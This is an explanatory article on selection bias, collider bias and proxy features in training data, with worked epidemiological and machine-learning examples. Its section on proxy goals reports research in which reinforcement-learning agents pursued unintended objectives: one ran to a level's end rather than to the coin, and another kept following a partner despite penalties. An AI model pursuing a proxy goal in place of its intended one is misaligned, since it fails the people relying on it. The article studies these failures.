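# Selection bias in training data, spurious causal beliefs and misgeneralization

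## What are selection bias, proxy features and misgeneralization?

Selection bias is a distortion that arises when the properties under study influence which cases enter the data. Epidemiologists have dealt with it since at least the 1940s, because they often have to learn about a whole population from people who go to a hospital, volunteer for a study or stay in a trial until the end. Machine-learning developers face the same problem, because someone has always chosen which images, documents or recordings of behaviour to collect, discard and label. A model trained on the remaining cases may learn a pattern that holds among them but hardly anywhere else. It then performs well in training and badly afterwards, which researchers call misgeneralization.

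### Berkson's hospital

The classic example of selection bias goes back to Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins explain in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (2004) that two diseases that are unrelated in the population can look related among hospital patients if each affects the chance of admission.

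For example, in a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 have condition A and 100 have condition B. The conditions occur independently, so 10 people have both. The hospital admits everyone with either condition and nobody else, so it has 190 patients.

| Group | Have B | Do not have B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, with A | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Town, without A | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Hospital, with A | 10 | 90 | 10% |
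| Hospital, without A | 90 | 0 | 100% |

In the town, knowing whether somebody has A doesn't help a doctor predict whether they have B. On the wards, every patient without A has B, because people with neither condition stayed at home. Each person's health is the same in both halves of the table, and the only difference is that 810 people are missing from the wards. The association between A and B therefore comes from how the sample was selected. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* makes this point about studies of hospital patients in the pandemic. A researcher who saw only the wards might conclude that A protects against B, but giving somebody A would not change their risk of B.

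Epidemiologists draw such situations as causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and a missing arrow means that there is no direct effect. The diagram for the hospital is A → admission ← B, with no arrow between A and B. Admission is a collider here, a common effect of two variables, so named because two arrowheads meet at it. A collider creates no association between its causes unless we condition on it, which means restricting the analysis to cases with one value of it, or comparing cases only within each value. Among people in hospital, the absence of one reason for admission makes the other more likely. This effect is commonly called "explaining away" (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021). In the invented town there are only two reasons for admission, so the absence of one makes the other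 certain. With more reasons, the effect would be weaker.

The relevant collider in a dataset is usually the selection node S, which records whether a case was included. Anyone who trains a model on the dataset has already conditioned on S = 1, often without noticing.

S need not be a direct effect of the two properties. Hernán and colleagues describe a gene variant and smoking, both of which cause heart disease, and a diuretic drug that doctors prescribe after diagnosing heart disease. The gene variant and smoking become associated among people who take the drug, as they do among people with heart disease. Taking the drug is an imperfect record of the collider, heart disease, so selecting people who take it partly restricts the sample to people with heart disease. Suppose a pharmacy in the town sells a painkiller to 80% of the people the hospital admitted, whichever condition they have, and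 to 10% of everyone else. A researcher working from the pharmacy's list would find 80 people with A, of whom 8 have B (still 10%), and 153 people without A, of whom 72 have B (47%). The false association is smaller but still large. Its size depends on the keep rates, the probabilities that each kind of case remains after collection and filtering.

### Confounding and selection

Confounding is the better-known source of misleading associations. It occurs when two variables share a common cause, called a confounder. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often because smoking leads to both, although the matches are harmless. If a researcher restricts the data to non-smokers, the association disappears. In the hospital example, restricting the data created the association. Restricting the data can therefore remove a bias or create one, and a researcher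 cannot tell which causal structure produced a table of counts without knowing how the cases came to be included.

Confounding and selection bias also differ in that random assignment rules out common causes of the treatment and the outcome, but doesn't prevent bias from people leaving the sample later. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes an imaginary trial in which 60 people are randomly assigned to eat meals with or without wasabi, 30 in each group. Within a year 17 people die in each group, so wasabi makes no difference. But many participants drop out before the investigator can record what happened to them, and dropping out is more common in the wasabi group and among people with heart disease. Among those who remain, 4 of 9 people in the wasabi group die (44%), compared with 11 of 22 in the other group (50%), so wasabi appears to lower the risk of death.

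Statisticians and economists often use "selection bias" for both structures. Selection can also affect results without a collider. As *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* points out, it can change the mix of people in whom a cause works strongly or weakly. If a drug helps the young more than the old and a study recruits mainly the young, the average effect in the study will be larger than in the population, even though selection has not made unrelated things look related.

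Both structures occur in training data. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues consider a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films higher than fans of horror do, which would make the audience's taste a confounder of genre and rating. Or the dataset may contain only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will look better in the data than it is.

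Whether a developer needs to know if confounding or selection is at work depends on the task. When the label produces the input, as a reviewer's opinion produces the text of a review, *DISCO* (2025) finds that the distinction is largely irrelevant to the remedy, and Veitch and colleagues derive a single statistical condition. When the input produces the label, as the text of a product review earns it "helpful" votes, their analysis calls for different corrections for confounding and for selection.

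### Proxy features and proxy goals

The core feature is the property the designer wants a model to use, such as the animal's shape when the model classifies animal photographs. A proxy feature correlates with the core feature or the label in the training data but may not elsewhere, like the grass behind most photographed cows. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a proxy feature that works on the training distribution and fails outside it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes classifiers that recognize cows on pasture but miss them on a beach. Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it is used on, as when a rating model trained on heavily reviewed films is used to rate all films.

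The cow example also shows that selection is not always to blame. Cows mostly stand on grass, so photographs would tend to show them there even without any filtering.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why shortcuts are hard to notice. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position would each have been enough to tell them apart. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers placed the objects elsewhere. An ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same collection, could not have exposed this, because its pictures would have gone through the same selection as the training pictures.

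An agent's goals can misgeneralize in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little of the intended reward, apparently because it is optimizing a different objective. This objective, called the proxy goal, leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. In the paper's best-known example, the agent ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training, instead of to the coin.

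*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the penalties. It still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before. By contrast, when they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability, not of goal. The training reward was correct, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can suffer from both.

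Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly than Langosco and colleagues do. Their definition applies to any kind of learning and doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally, let alone desire one. In one case that involved no reward, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to obtain through questions. When given 6 + 2, Gopher responded with a question about the value of 6. Every example had unknowns, so a policy of always producing at least one question before answering fitted the examples as well as the intended policy did.

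### When does a model have a causal belief?

Fitting a classifier to associations involves no causal claim. Trained on the invented hospital's records, a classifier would predict B for all 90 patients without A and be right every time. It would stay right as long as the hospital kept its admission rule. In the town, it would predict B for 900 people, of whom 90 have it. Using the proxy was correct on the training distribution, and the mistake is applying the rule elsewhere.

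A small model in Hardt and Recht shows what a causal claim would add. Half of a population exercises, and nobody who exercises is overweight or has heart disease. Those who do not exercise have a one-in-three chance of being overweight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of heart disease. Heart disease then affects one person in six overall and one in three of the overweight. Making everyone overweight without changing their exercise habits would leave the overall rate at one in six. Being overweight is good evidence of heart disease in this population, but changing people's weight has no effect on the disease.

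Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes representationalists, who look for an internal state that carries the belief, from dispositionalists, who define a belief by its correspondence to behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from a causal model that tracks the system's decisions, and makes no claim about the system's actual cognitive architecture. It compares this to saying that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. In this sense, a spurious causal belief is a disposition to predict or act as though a proxy caused the outcome. Evidence for such a belief comes from changing the proxy alone and observing whether the model's predictions or actions change.

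Fawkes's *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) gives the example of a film review in which replacing one actor's name with another's should not change the predicted sentiment. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a property Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z, all else equal.

An association in the data cannot replace this test. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In this dataset, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava point out in *UNMASK* (2026) that this figure alone does not show that a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. For each suspected cue, they had a language model make minimal changes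 to the text that removed the cue but preserved the relation between the sentences. After a program confirmed that the cue was gone and a second language model checked the meaning, they measured how much the classifier's probabilities had changed.

For a classifier, this is a thin notion of belief. Editing an input can show that the output depends on the proxy, but not that the model represents the proxy as a cause. A doctor who knows the admission rule will also revise her estimate of B when she reads that a patient lacks A, without believing that A prevents B. Actions are stronger evidence of a causal belief. If an agent tasked with reducing B tried to spread A, it would be acting as though the correlation on the wards meant that A prevents B.

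An agent's behaviour in training often doesn't show whether it would misgeneralize. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. They construct two causal models that agree on the outcomes of both treatments in training. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at the same value. Under the first model, treatment 1 now gives the desired outcome in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 does so in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An observer who has seen only the training environment cannot tell which model guides the system.

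Broader experience leaves fewer possibilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that learns which intervention is in force and responds to each with small regret, meaning that it scores close to the best possible. In almost all cases, one can use the agent's responses to recover an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters to its score, and the model's error falls to zero as the regret does. But a training set filtered down to a narrow range of situations will seldom contain such a variety of interventions, and then the theorem does not apply.

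Selection can thus make a proxy fit the kept data as well as the core feature does, but it does not determine which of the two a model will use. A convolutional network, whose design makes it largely insensitive to where an object sits, could not have learned the position shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues found, even from the same images of stars and moons. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs, and BERT relied on nine of ten candidate cues while RoBERTa relied on six. Because varied training environments and available proxies are both common, Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization to depend mostly on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a model and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. If they are right, a theory of selection could predict when a proxy is available, but much less about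 when a model will use it. The usefulness of the epidemiologists' theory depends on how much of misgeneralization follows from the way people selected the data, and how much from the way models learn.

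## Which filtering rules create a false association?

If a feature and a label both affect whether an example stays in a dataset, selection can create an association between them, depending on how the two effects combine. To work out whether it does, epidemiologists need a causal diagram and four keep rates, one for each combination of feature and label values.

### Selection as a common effect

By 2004 epidemiologists had separate names for many biases that come from who ends up in a study, such as volunteer bias, nonresponse bias and healthy-worker bias. Hernán and colleagues argued that these share one structure. In each, the researchers condition on a common effect of the exposure (or one of its causes) and the outcome (or one of its causes). The exposure is the suspected cause, such as a drug or a habit, and the outcome is usually a disease. For training data, we can treat the feature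 as the exposure and the label as the outcome.

The words "or a cause" matter because selection can associate a feature with a label without depending directly on either. In one of their examples, researchers recruit volunteers for a study of smoking and heart disease. A family history of heart disease raises people's risk and makes them more likely to sign up. A healthy lifestyle makes people less likely to smoke and more likely to sign up. Neither smoking nor heart disease directly affects who signs up. But explaining away makes a family history more common among volunteers with an unhealthy lifestyle, so the smokers in the study may well have more heart disease than smokers elsewhere. A developer who checked only that a filter ignores the feature and the label would miss this kind of bias.

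### The selection odds ratio

The diagram shows that a false association is possible, and an odds ratio measures its size. The odds of a positive label are its probability divided by the probability of a negative label. The odds ratio is the odds among examples with the feature divided by the odds among examples without it. A ratio of 1 means there is no association.

Let p₁₁ be the share of the population that has the feature and a positive label, p₁₀ the share with the feature and a negative label, and p₀₁ and p₀₀ the corresponding shares without the feature. The odds ratio in the population is then

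OR = (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁).

Now let s₁₁, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₀₀ be the keep rates of the four groups. After filtering, the share of the first group is p₁₁ × s₁₁ divided by the overall proportion kept, and likewise for the others. The overall proportion appears twice above the line and twice below it, so it cancels:

OR in kept data = OR × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁).

The last factor is the selection odds ratio. Each keep rate is an average over everyone in its group, so the formula holds regardless of why people were kept or dropped. It also applies to the volunteers, although neither smoking nor heart disease directly affected their decision to volunteer.

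Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, write the keep rate for exposure X and outcome Y as

log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY.

When X and Y are both yes-or-no variables, the selection odds ratio is exp(δ₃), where δ₃ is the interaction between X and Y in the selection rule. It does not depend on δ₁ and δ₂, which describe how strongly each variable affects selection by itself. If the interaction is zero, even very strong selection on both variables does not change the odds ratio between X and Y.

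A similar result holds when the label is a number, such as a rating. If the keep rates follow the equation, the slope of a linear regression shifts by δ₃ times the variance of the ratings around the regression line. Gkatzionis and colleagues also simulated other rules, including one that kept cases only when a hidden score was very high or very low. For a yes-or-no exposure, the bias still grew linearly with the fitted δ₃.

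### Two filters on the same reviews

Suppose an online shop has 400 customer reviews. Of the 200 that mention delivery, 100 are positive and 100 are negative, and the 200 that don't mention it are split the same way. Whether a review mentions delivery is therefore unrelated to whether it is positive. The shop then tries two ways of filtering the reviews.

| Reviews | Delivery, positive | Delivery, negative | No delivery, positive | No delivery, negative | Odds ratio |
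|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Moderators delete delivery complaints | 90 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 3 |
| Two separate filters | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 1 |

In the first version, moderators forward most delivery complaints to the courier and delete them. They keep 30% of the negative reviews that mention delivery and 90% of all other reviews. Of the remaining reviews that mention delivery, 75% are positive, compared with 50% of the others. The selection odds ratio is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9) = 3, and since the original odds ratio was 1, the whole association comes from the moderators' deletions. A model trained on these reviews could learn that the word "delivery" indicates a happy customer.

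In the second version, one program removes half of the reviews that mention delivery, and another keeps 80% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Among reviews that mention delivery, the keep rates are 0.4 for positive reviews and 0.2 for negative ones. Among the rest, they are 0.8 and 0.4. The selection odds ratio is therefore (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1. Selection now depends heavily on both properties, but the filters change only how common each property is. Two thirds of the remaining reviews are positive whether or not they mention delivery.

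*Causal Inference* gives a medical example of the second case. An operation removes a tumour, while a gene variant raises the risk of a heart attack through cholesterol. A patient survives only by escaping both dangers and any others. If the dangers are unrelated, the chance of surviving is a product of one term for the operation and one for the gene, so the operation and the gene variant remain unrelated among the survivors. They are associated among the dead, because the chance of dying is one minus that product, which is not itself a product of two such terms. The same happens with the shop's rejected reviews. The two programs together discard 60, 80, 20 and 60 reviews from the four groups, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. If the shop trained a model on its rejects, the training data would contain an association that is absent from both the original reviews and the kept ones.

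The protection also disappears if the two filters share a hidden cause. Suppose one program targets reviews that mention delivery and the other targets negative reviews, and each lets through 80% of the long reviews it targets but only 20% of the short ones. Half the reviews in each group are long. The selection odds ratio is 1 among long reviews and 1 among short reviews. When we pool them, the keep rates for reviews that mention delivery are 0.5 if positive and 0.34 if negative, and the rates for the other reviews are 1 if positive and 0.5 if negative. The selection odds ratio falls to 0.74. The rates no longer multiply because both programs remove more of the short reviews they target.

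"Independent effects" can mean several things here, and only one of them avoids a false association. Suppose a mention of delivery and a positive verdict each multiply the odds of keeping a review by four, regardless of the other property. If the shop keeps 20% of reviews with neither property, it will keep 50% of those with one and 80% of those with both. A logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, would find no interaction between the two properties. There is none in percentage points either, because each property adds 30. The selection odds ratio is still (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64. This is a problem for anyone trying to undo selection, because researchers often model it with logistic regression and leave out the interactions, as Gkatzionis and colleagues note.

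### Why the diagram does not give the direction

Filters that create opposite associations can have the same causal diagram. If the shop keeps every review that mentions delivery *or* is positive, and 10% of the rest, the selection odds ratio is 0.1. If it keeps every review that mentions delivery *and* is positive, and 10% of the rest, the ratio is 10. The diagram is delivery → S ← verdict in both cases. Hernán and colleagues made the same point about two causes of death. Among people who died, the causes become negatively associated if either one is enough to kill, and positively associated if it takes both.

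In general, the association is negative when having both properties raises the keep rate by less than the product of their separate effects, and positive when it raises it by more. Early COVID-19 testing in Britain was close to an "or" rule. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* gives a simplified account in which only frontline health workers and people with symptoms bad enough for hospital got a test. The only people with mild symptoms in the data were therefore health workers. This would have made health workers appear to get milder disease, even if their heavier exposure to the virus made them sicker than average.

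### Keeping only the typical examples

A filter can also turn a feature that is independent of the label into a proxy. For example, a set of 400 animal photographs might contain 100 each of cows on grass, cows elsewhere, other animals on grass and other animals elsewhere. The label is "cow" or "not cow", shape is again the core feature, and grass is the proxy. A curator who wants typical pictures keeps only the cows on grass and the other animals elsewhere.

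The curator has not changed how the label depends on a picture's contents, since the share of "cow" labels is the same as before for each remaining combination of shape and background. But grass, which did not predict the label in the full collection, now predicts it perfectly by itself. The 200 remaining pictures also cannot show whether the label depends on shape or on grass, because the curator removed the 200 pictures that would distinguish the two.

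The curator has violated positivity, the condition that every relevant combination of properties has some chance of being in the data. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a chemical that people encounter only at work, so people without a job have no chance of exposure. Weighting, a common correction for selection, lets each kept case stand in for similar cases that the filter dropped. It cannot do this when the keep rate is zero, because no similar cases remain.

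Keeping even a small fraction of the untypical pictures, instead of none, makes a large difference to the data. If the curator had kept 10% of them, there would be 10 cows elsewhere and 10 other animals on grass. The odds ratio between grass and the label would be 100, and grass would still predict the label correctly for 91% of the pictures, but in all 20 exceptions the label would match the animal's shape.

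### What each kind of selection predicts

These cases make it possible to predict what a filter will do from what its keep rate depends on.

| Keep rate depends on | Odds ratio of feature and label | Share of positive labels at a given feature value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unchanged | Unchanged | A random tenth of the reviews |
| The feature only | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removing half the reviews that mention delivery |
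| The label only | Unchanged | Shifts | Keeping 80% of positive and 40% of negative reviews |
| Both, as a product | Unchanged | Shifts if the label term varies | Running those two filters separately |
| Both, in any other way | Multiplied by the selection odds ratio | Shifts for at least one value | Deleting delivery complaints |
| Two features together, but not the label | Can change for either feature alone | Unchanged once both features are known, where any examples remain | Keeping cows on grass and other animals elsewhere |

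*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* (Chung and Lin, 2023) derives similar predictions for logistic regression. Selection on the exposure alone leaves the estimated odds ratio unbiased, and selection on the outcome alone changes only the intercept, which sets the baseline rate. Selection on both the exposure and the outcome biases the odds ratio and the intercept. This last result is consistent with the harmless pair of filters because the paper's selection model adds the two effects on the logistic scale. Effects that add on that scale can still cause bias without an interaction, as with the 20%, 50% and 80% keep rates.

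The last row of the table is probably the main concern for image and text datasets. These datasets have many features, and a curator can easily select on several at once without ever seeing a label. This selection doesn't change the relationship between the label and the whole input, but it can make a single feature a much better predictor of the label than it was before.

### Why case-control studies use odds ratios

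Epidemiologists deliberately select on the label, as in the third row of the table, when they study a rare disease. Following a random sample until enough people fall ill would take a very long time, so in a case-control study they collect people who already have the disease (the cases) and a much smaller fraction of the people who don't (the controls).

Suppose that 10,000 people have been exposed to a chemical and 90,000 have not. A disease affects 200 (2%) of the exposed and 900 (1%) of the unexposed. Investigators enrol all 1,100 patients and a random 1% of the healthy people, which gives them 98 exposed and 891 unexposed controls. In this sample, 67% of the exposed and 50% of the unexposed are ill. These percentages greatly overstate the risks, and their ratio is 1.34, whereas the risk ratio in the population is 2. But the odds ratio is 2.02 in both the sample and the population. The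 investigators sampled cases at one rate and controls at another, regardless of exposure, so the two rates cancel in the odds ratio. When a disease is rare, as it is here, the odds ratio is also close to the risk ratio, which is what the investigators wanted to estimate.

A classifier trained on a case-control sample would learn the right odds ratio but far too high a rate of disease. Kenah (2020) notes in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* that calculating risks from case-control data requires outside information about the population, such as how common the disease is.

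The cancellation depends on how the investigators choose their controls. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of whether taking oestrogen after the menopause affects the risk of a heart attack. The investigators pick controls preferentially from women with a hip fracture. Oestrogen protects against hip fractures, so women who take it are less likely to become controls. Suppose that the drug halves the risk of a fracture and has no effect on the heart, and that every control has a fracture. Among women who haven't had a heart attack, those who don't take the drug are then twice as likely to enter the study as those who do, while heart patients are equally likely to enter whether or not they take it. The selection odds ratio is 2, and oestrogen appears to double the odds of a heart attack. Selecting only the controls on an effect of oestrogen is enough to create this false association, even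 though the investigators never selected on oestrogen use itself.

### How large the bias gets

In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) disputed the common assumption that selection makes a sample unrepresentative but has little effect on the associations in it. The assumption is safer when all four keep rates are high. If they are all between 80% and 100%, the formula limits the selection odds ratio to between 0.64 and 1.56. If they are between 1% and 10%, the ratio can be anything from 0.01 to 100. A filter that discards most examples can therefore distort associations much more, though it may not distort them at all.

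A Taiwanese health survey provides an example of mild selection that can be checked against the full data. Of 15,247 adults, 88% agreed to let researchers link their answers to insurance records. Chung and Lin found that, among all the adults, smokers had 0.69 times the odds of nonsmokers of having had a proctoscopy, an examination of the rectum, in the past year. Among those who agreed to the linkage, the figure was 0.76. This is only 1.10 times the full-data figure, so the conclusion that smokers had lower odds of having had the examination still holds.

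COVID-19 studies often relied on far smaller fractions of participants. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith and colleagues examined 2,556 characteristics of people in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Of its 486,967 participants, 1,410 had data on COVID-19 testing by April 2020. Having had a test was associated with 811 of the characteristics (32%), including air pollution, medication, blood pressure and ancestry. About a third of the variables a researcher might have studied were therefore already linked to S, as was infection, which prompted many of the tests. This doesn't show that all 811 characteristics became falsely associated with the disease.

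The reported effects of ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs, varied widely between samples. In an early version of the data from a British symptom-tracking app, users on these drugs had more than four times the odds of reporting COVID-19. In a later, larger version, they had about twice the odds. Among users who had been tested, the drugs looked mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation, and the researchers who analysed the app data had also found that non-random participation could explain the association.

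Griffith and colleagues also asked how easily selection alone could produce a result like the apparent protective effect of smoking. They assumed that 27% of the population but only 5% of the sample smoked, that smoking had no effect on infection, and that smoking and infection could both affect selection, with a modest interaction. Of the combinations of settings they tried, 40% produced a false association of at least twofold in either direction. This percentage depends on which settings they chose, so it doesn't measure how often real studies find false associations.

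Millard, Fernández-Sanlés and colleagues (2022) tested the formula more directly in *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19*. They simulated a population of 421,037 people, the same size as the UK Biobank group they were studying. In the simulation, body mass index (BMI) had no effect on infection, but BMI and infection both affected who got a test. Each of the 1,000 runs selected about 18,000 people.

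| Interaction in the log keep rate | Average bias in the log odds ratio | Apparent odds ratio (truth: 1) | 95% confidence intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 96% |
| −0.162 ("plausible") | −0.161 | 0.85 | 3% |
| −0.245 ("extreme") | −0.244 | 0.78 | 0% |

The bias was almost exactly equal to the interaction, as expected from the formula. With the "plausible" interaction, each additional standard deviation of BMI seemed to reduce the odds of infection by 15%. The confidence intervals nearly always excluded the true value because they account for chance but not for selection. A larger sample collected in the same way would have narrowed them around the wrong value.

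Millard and colleagues built the interaction into the data, so the close match confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of the size of the bias in a particular real study. A correction from one dataset may also be wrong for another. In their second set of simulations, based on a birth cohort from the Bristol area, the plausible interaction was positive (0.053), and so was the bias (0.052). The real cohorts differed in similar ways, with better-educated people more likely than others to have infection data in the Bristol cohort and less likely in UK Biobank.

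Counting everyone without a test as uninfected, a tempting way to label incomplete training data, can create a false association even though it excludes no one. In the UK Biobank simulation with no interaction, it produced a false odds ratio of nearly 1.2, while analysing only the tested people gave the right answer. This happened because the untested group included infected people, and how many depended on BMI. With the "plausible" interaction, the two errors happened to offset each other, and the odds ratio was 1.03.

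Like the classifier trained on the hospital's records, a model trained on COVID-19 tests can still predict well where the same selection applies. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* gives the example of a model from London that predicts test results in the north-east of England.

### Selection bias without a collider

Kenah objects that Hernán and colleagues' definition of selection bias is too narrow, because it covers only biases that would arise even if the exposure had no effect. His counterexample is a hypothetical cohort that the epidemiologist Sander Greenland described in 1977, in which exposure was unrelated to who dropped out. The risk ratio among those who remained differed from the risk ratio in the full cohort if exposure affected the disease, but not if it had no effect.

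For example, in a hypothetical study, 300 frail and 300 robust people take a drug, while another 300 of each do not. Among the frail, the drug raises the rate of an illness from 30% to 70%. Among the robust, the rate is 10% with or without it. Overall, the drug doubles the rate, from 20% to 40%. Then two thirds of the frail people in both the treated and untreated groups drop out, and all the robust people stay. Among those who remain, the rate is 15% without the drug and 25% with it, a ratio of 1.67 instead of 2.

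In the diagram, frailty has arrows to dropping out and to illness, and the drug has an arrow only to illness. No two arrows meet at S, so checking for colliders at S would miss the problem. Among people who fall ill, 88% of those on the drug are frail, compared with 75% of those not on it, so those on the drug drop out at a higher rate. The problem is visible in the four keep rates, which give a selection odds ratio of 0.71.

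Kenah proposes a definition that catches both kinds of bias. A study is free of selection bias if at least one of two conditions holds, given a suitable set of measured background variables:

- **Cohort condition:** if we set the exposure, selection is independent of the outcome among people with the same exposure.
- **Case-control condition:** if we set the outcome, selection is independent of the exposure among people with the same outcome.

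Researchers can estimate risks, risk ratios and odds ratios under the first condition, but only odds ratios under the second. In the drug example, neither condition holds unless researchers compare people of equal frailty, in which case the cohort condition holds. Kenah also gives a version for associations that need not be causal, which fits a classifier better. It requires only that selection be independent of the label given the feature, or of the feature given the label, with background variables held fixed.

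This definition is stricter than necessary to keep the odds ratio at 1. The shop's two separate filters violate both conditions, since the keep rate depends on the verdict and on the mention of delivery, but the odds ratio stays at 1. The warning is still useful, because the filters raised the share of positive reviews from half to two thirds. A model trained to output probabilities would overestimate the chance that each review is positive, although it would not learn a false association between delivery and the verdict.

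Training sets often go through several rounds of selection, and *Graphical tools for detection and control of selection bias with multiple exposures* (2024) extends Kenah's approach to overlapping or nested samples. Even with several rounds, Kenah's conditions only connect the kept data to the population that was originally eligible. If the shop corrected for everything its moderators deleted, it would know what its reviewers thought, but not what customers who never write reviews think.

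## How do causal diagrams predict which features will fail after training?

The classifier trained on the invented hospital's records failed only outside the wards. To predict which features will fail, a developer therefore has to know how the new setting will differ from the one the data came from. Causal diagrams can show these differences too, but the notation is confusing because researchers use the letter S in two ways.

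### Two meanings of S

In the diagrams so far, S recorded whether a case was kept, and arrows pointed into it. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's selection diagrams use S for a difference between settings. They draw S as a square with an arrow to a variable whose mechanism may differ between settings. A variable's mechanism is the process that produces its value from its direct causes, such as a hospital's policy on who gets a drug. Selection diagrams are part of the theory of transportability, which sets out when researchers can apply a result from one setting to another.

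*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) uses S in the first sense and *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses it in the second, so readers need to check which sense a paper uses, even among papers from the same group.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case that fits both meanings. A model predicts which patients will return to hospital with heart failure, using severe asthma as one of its inputs. The two conditions are unrelated in the population, but both lead to admission.

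```
heart failure ──→ S ←── asthma
                  ↑
                  E
```

S records whether the hospital admitted the patient. E, the environment, records which hospital it was and therefore which admission policy applied. In a selection diagram, E would be the square node labeled S.

Suppose that one person in ten has heart failure and that the model learns at a specialist hospital, which admits 90% of people with both heart failure and asthma, 60% of people with only one of them and 2% of people with neither. Among its patients without asthma, 77% have heart failure. A community hospital admits 95%, 80% and 40% of the same groups, and only 18% of its patients without asthma have heart failure. The selection odds ratio is 0.05 at the first hospital and 0.59 at the second. Asthma helps predict heart failure among admitted patients because both conditions have arrows into S (admission),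 and the prediction fails at the second hospital because E (the hospital) also has an arrow into S.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Two kinds of dataset shift are relatively easy to handle. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes but the probability of each label given the inputs, P(Y | X), does not, as when a clinic starts to see older patients, in whom age and symptoms predict disease as they did before. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not, as when a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. Selecting cases by the inputs alone produces covariate shift, and selecting them by the label alone produces label shift, as predicted for filtered reviews.

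A developer can correct for label shift by adjusting only the model's output, if they know how common the label is in the new setting. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people might give a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of the people at a clinic have the disease, the developer uses Bayes' rule to divide those odds by nine, and the chance falls to 31%.

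Covariate shift may need no correction if the model is flexible enough. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) fitted a straight line and a curve to the same data. The curve still predicted well when the inputs moved to a different range, because it had captured the true relationship. The line had approximated that relationship only where most of the training data lay.

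Dockès and colleagues also simulated a harder case, in which a model estimates the volume of a tumour (Y) from a scan (X). The scan depends on the volume and on the dose of a contrast agent (M), a substance that makes tissue easier to see:

X = Y + M + noise.

Training cases were selected from this population in three ways. When selection was unrelated to the scan and the tumour, there was no shift. When selection depended on the scan, as when a clinic discards poor images, it caused covariate shift. When patients with a low dose were less likely to enter the data, P(Y | X) changed, so the model learned the wrong relationship.

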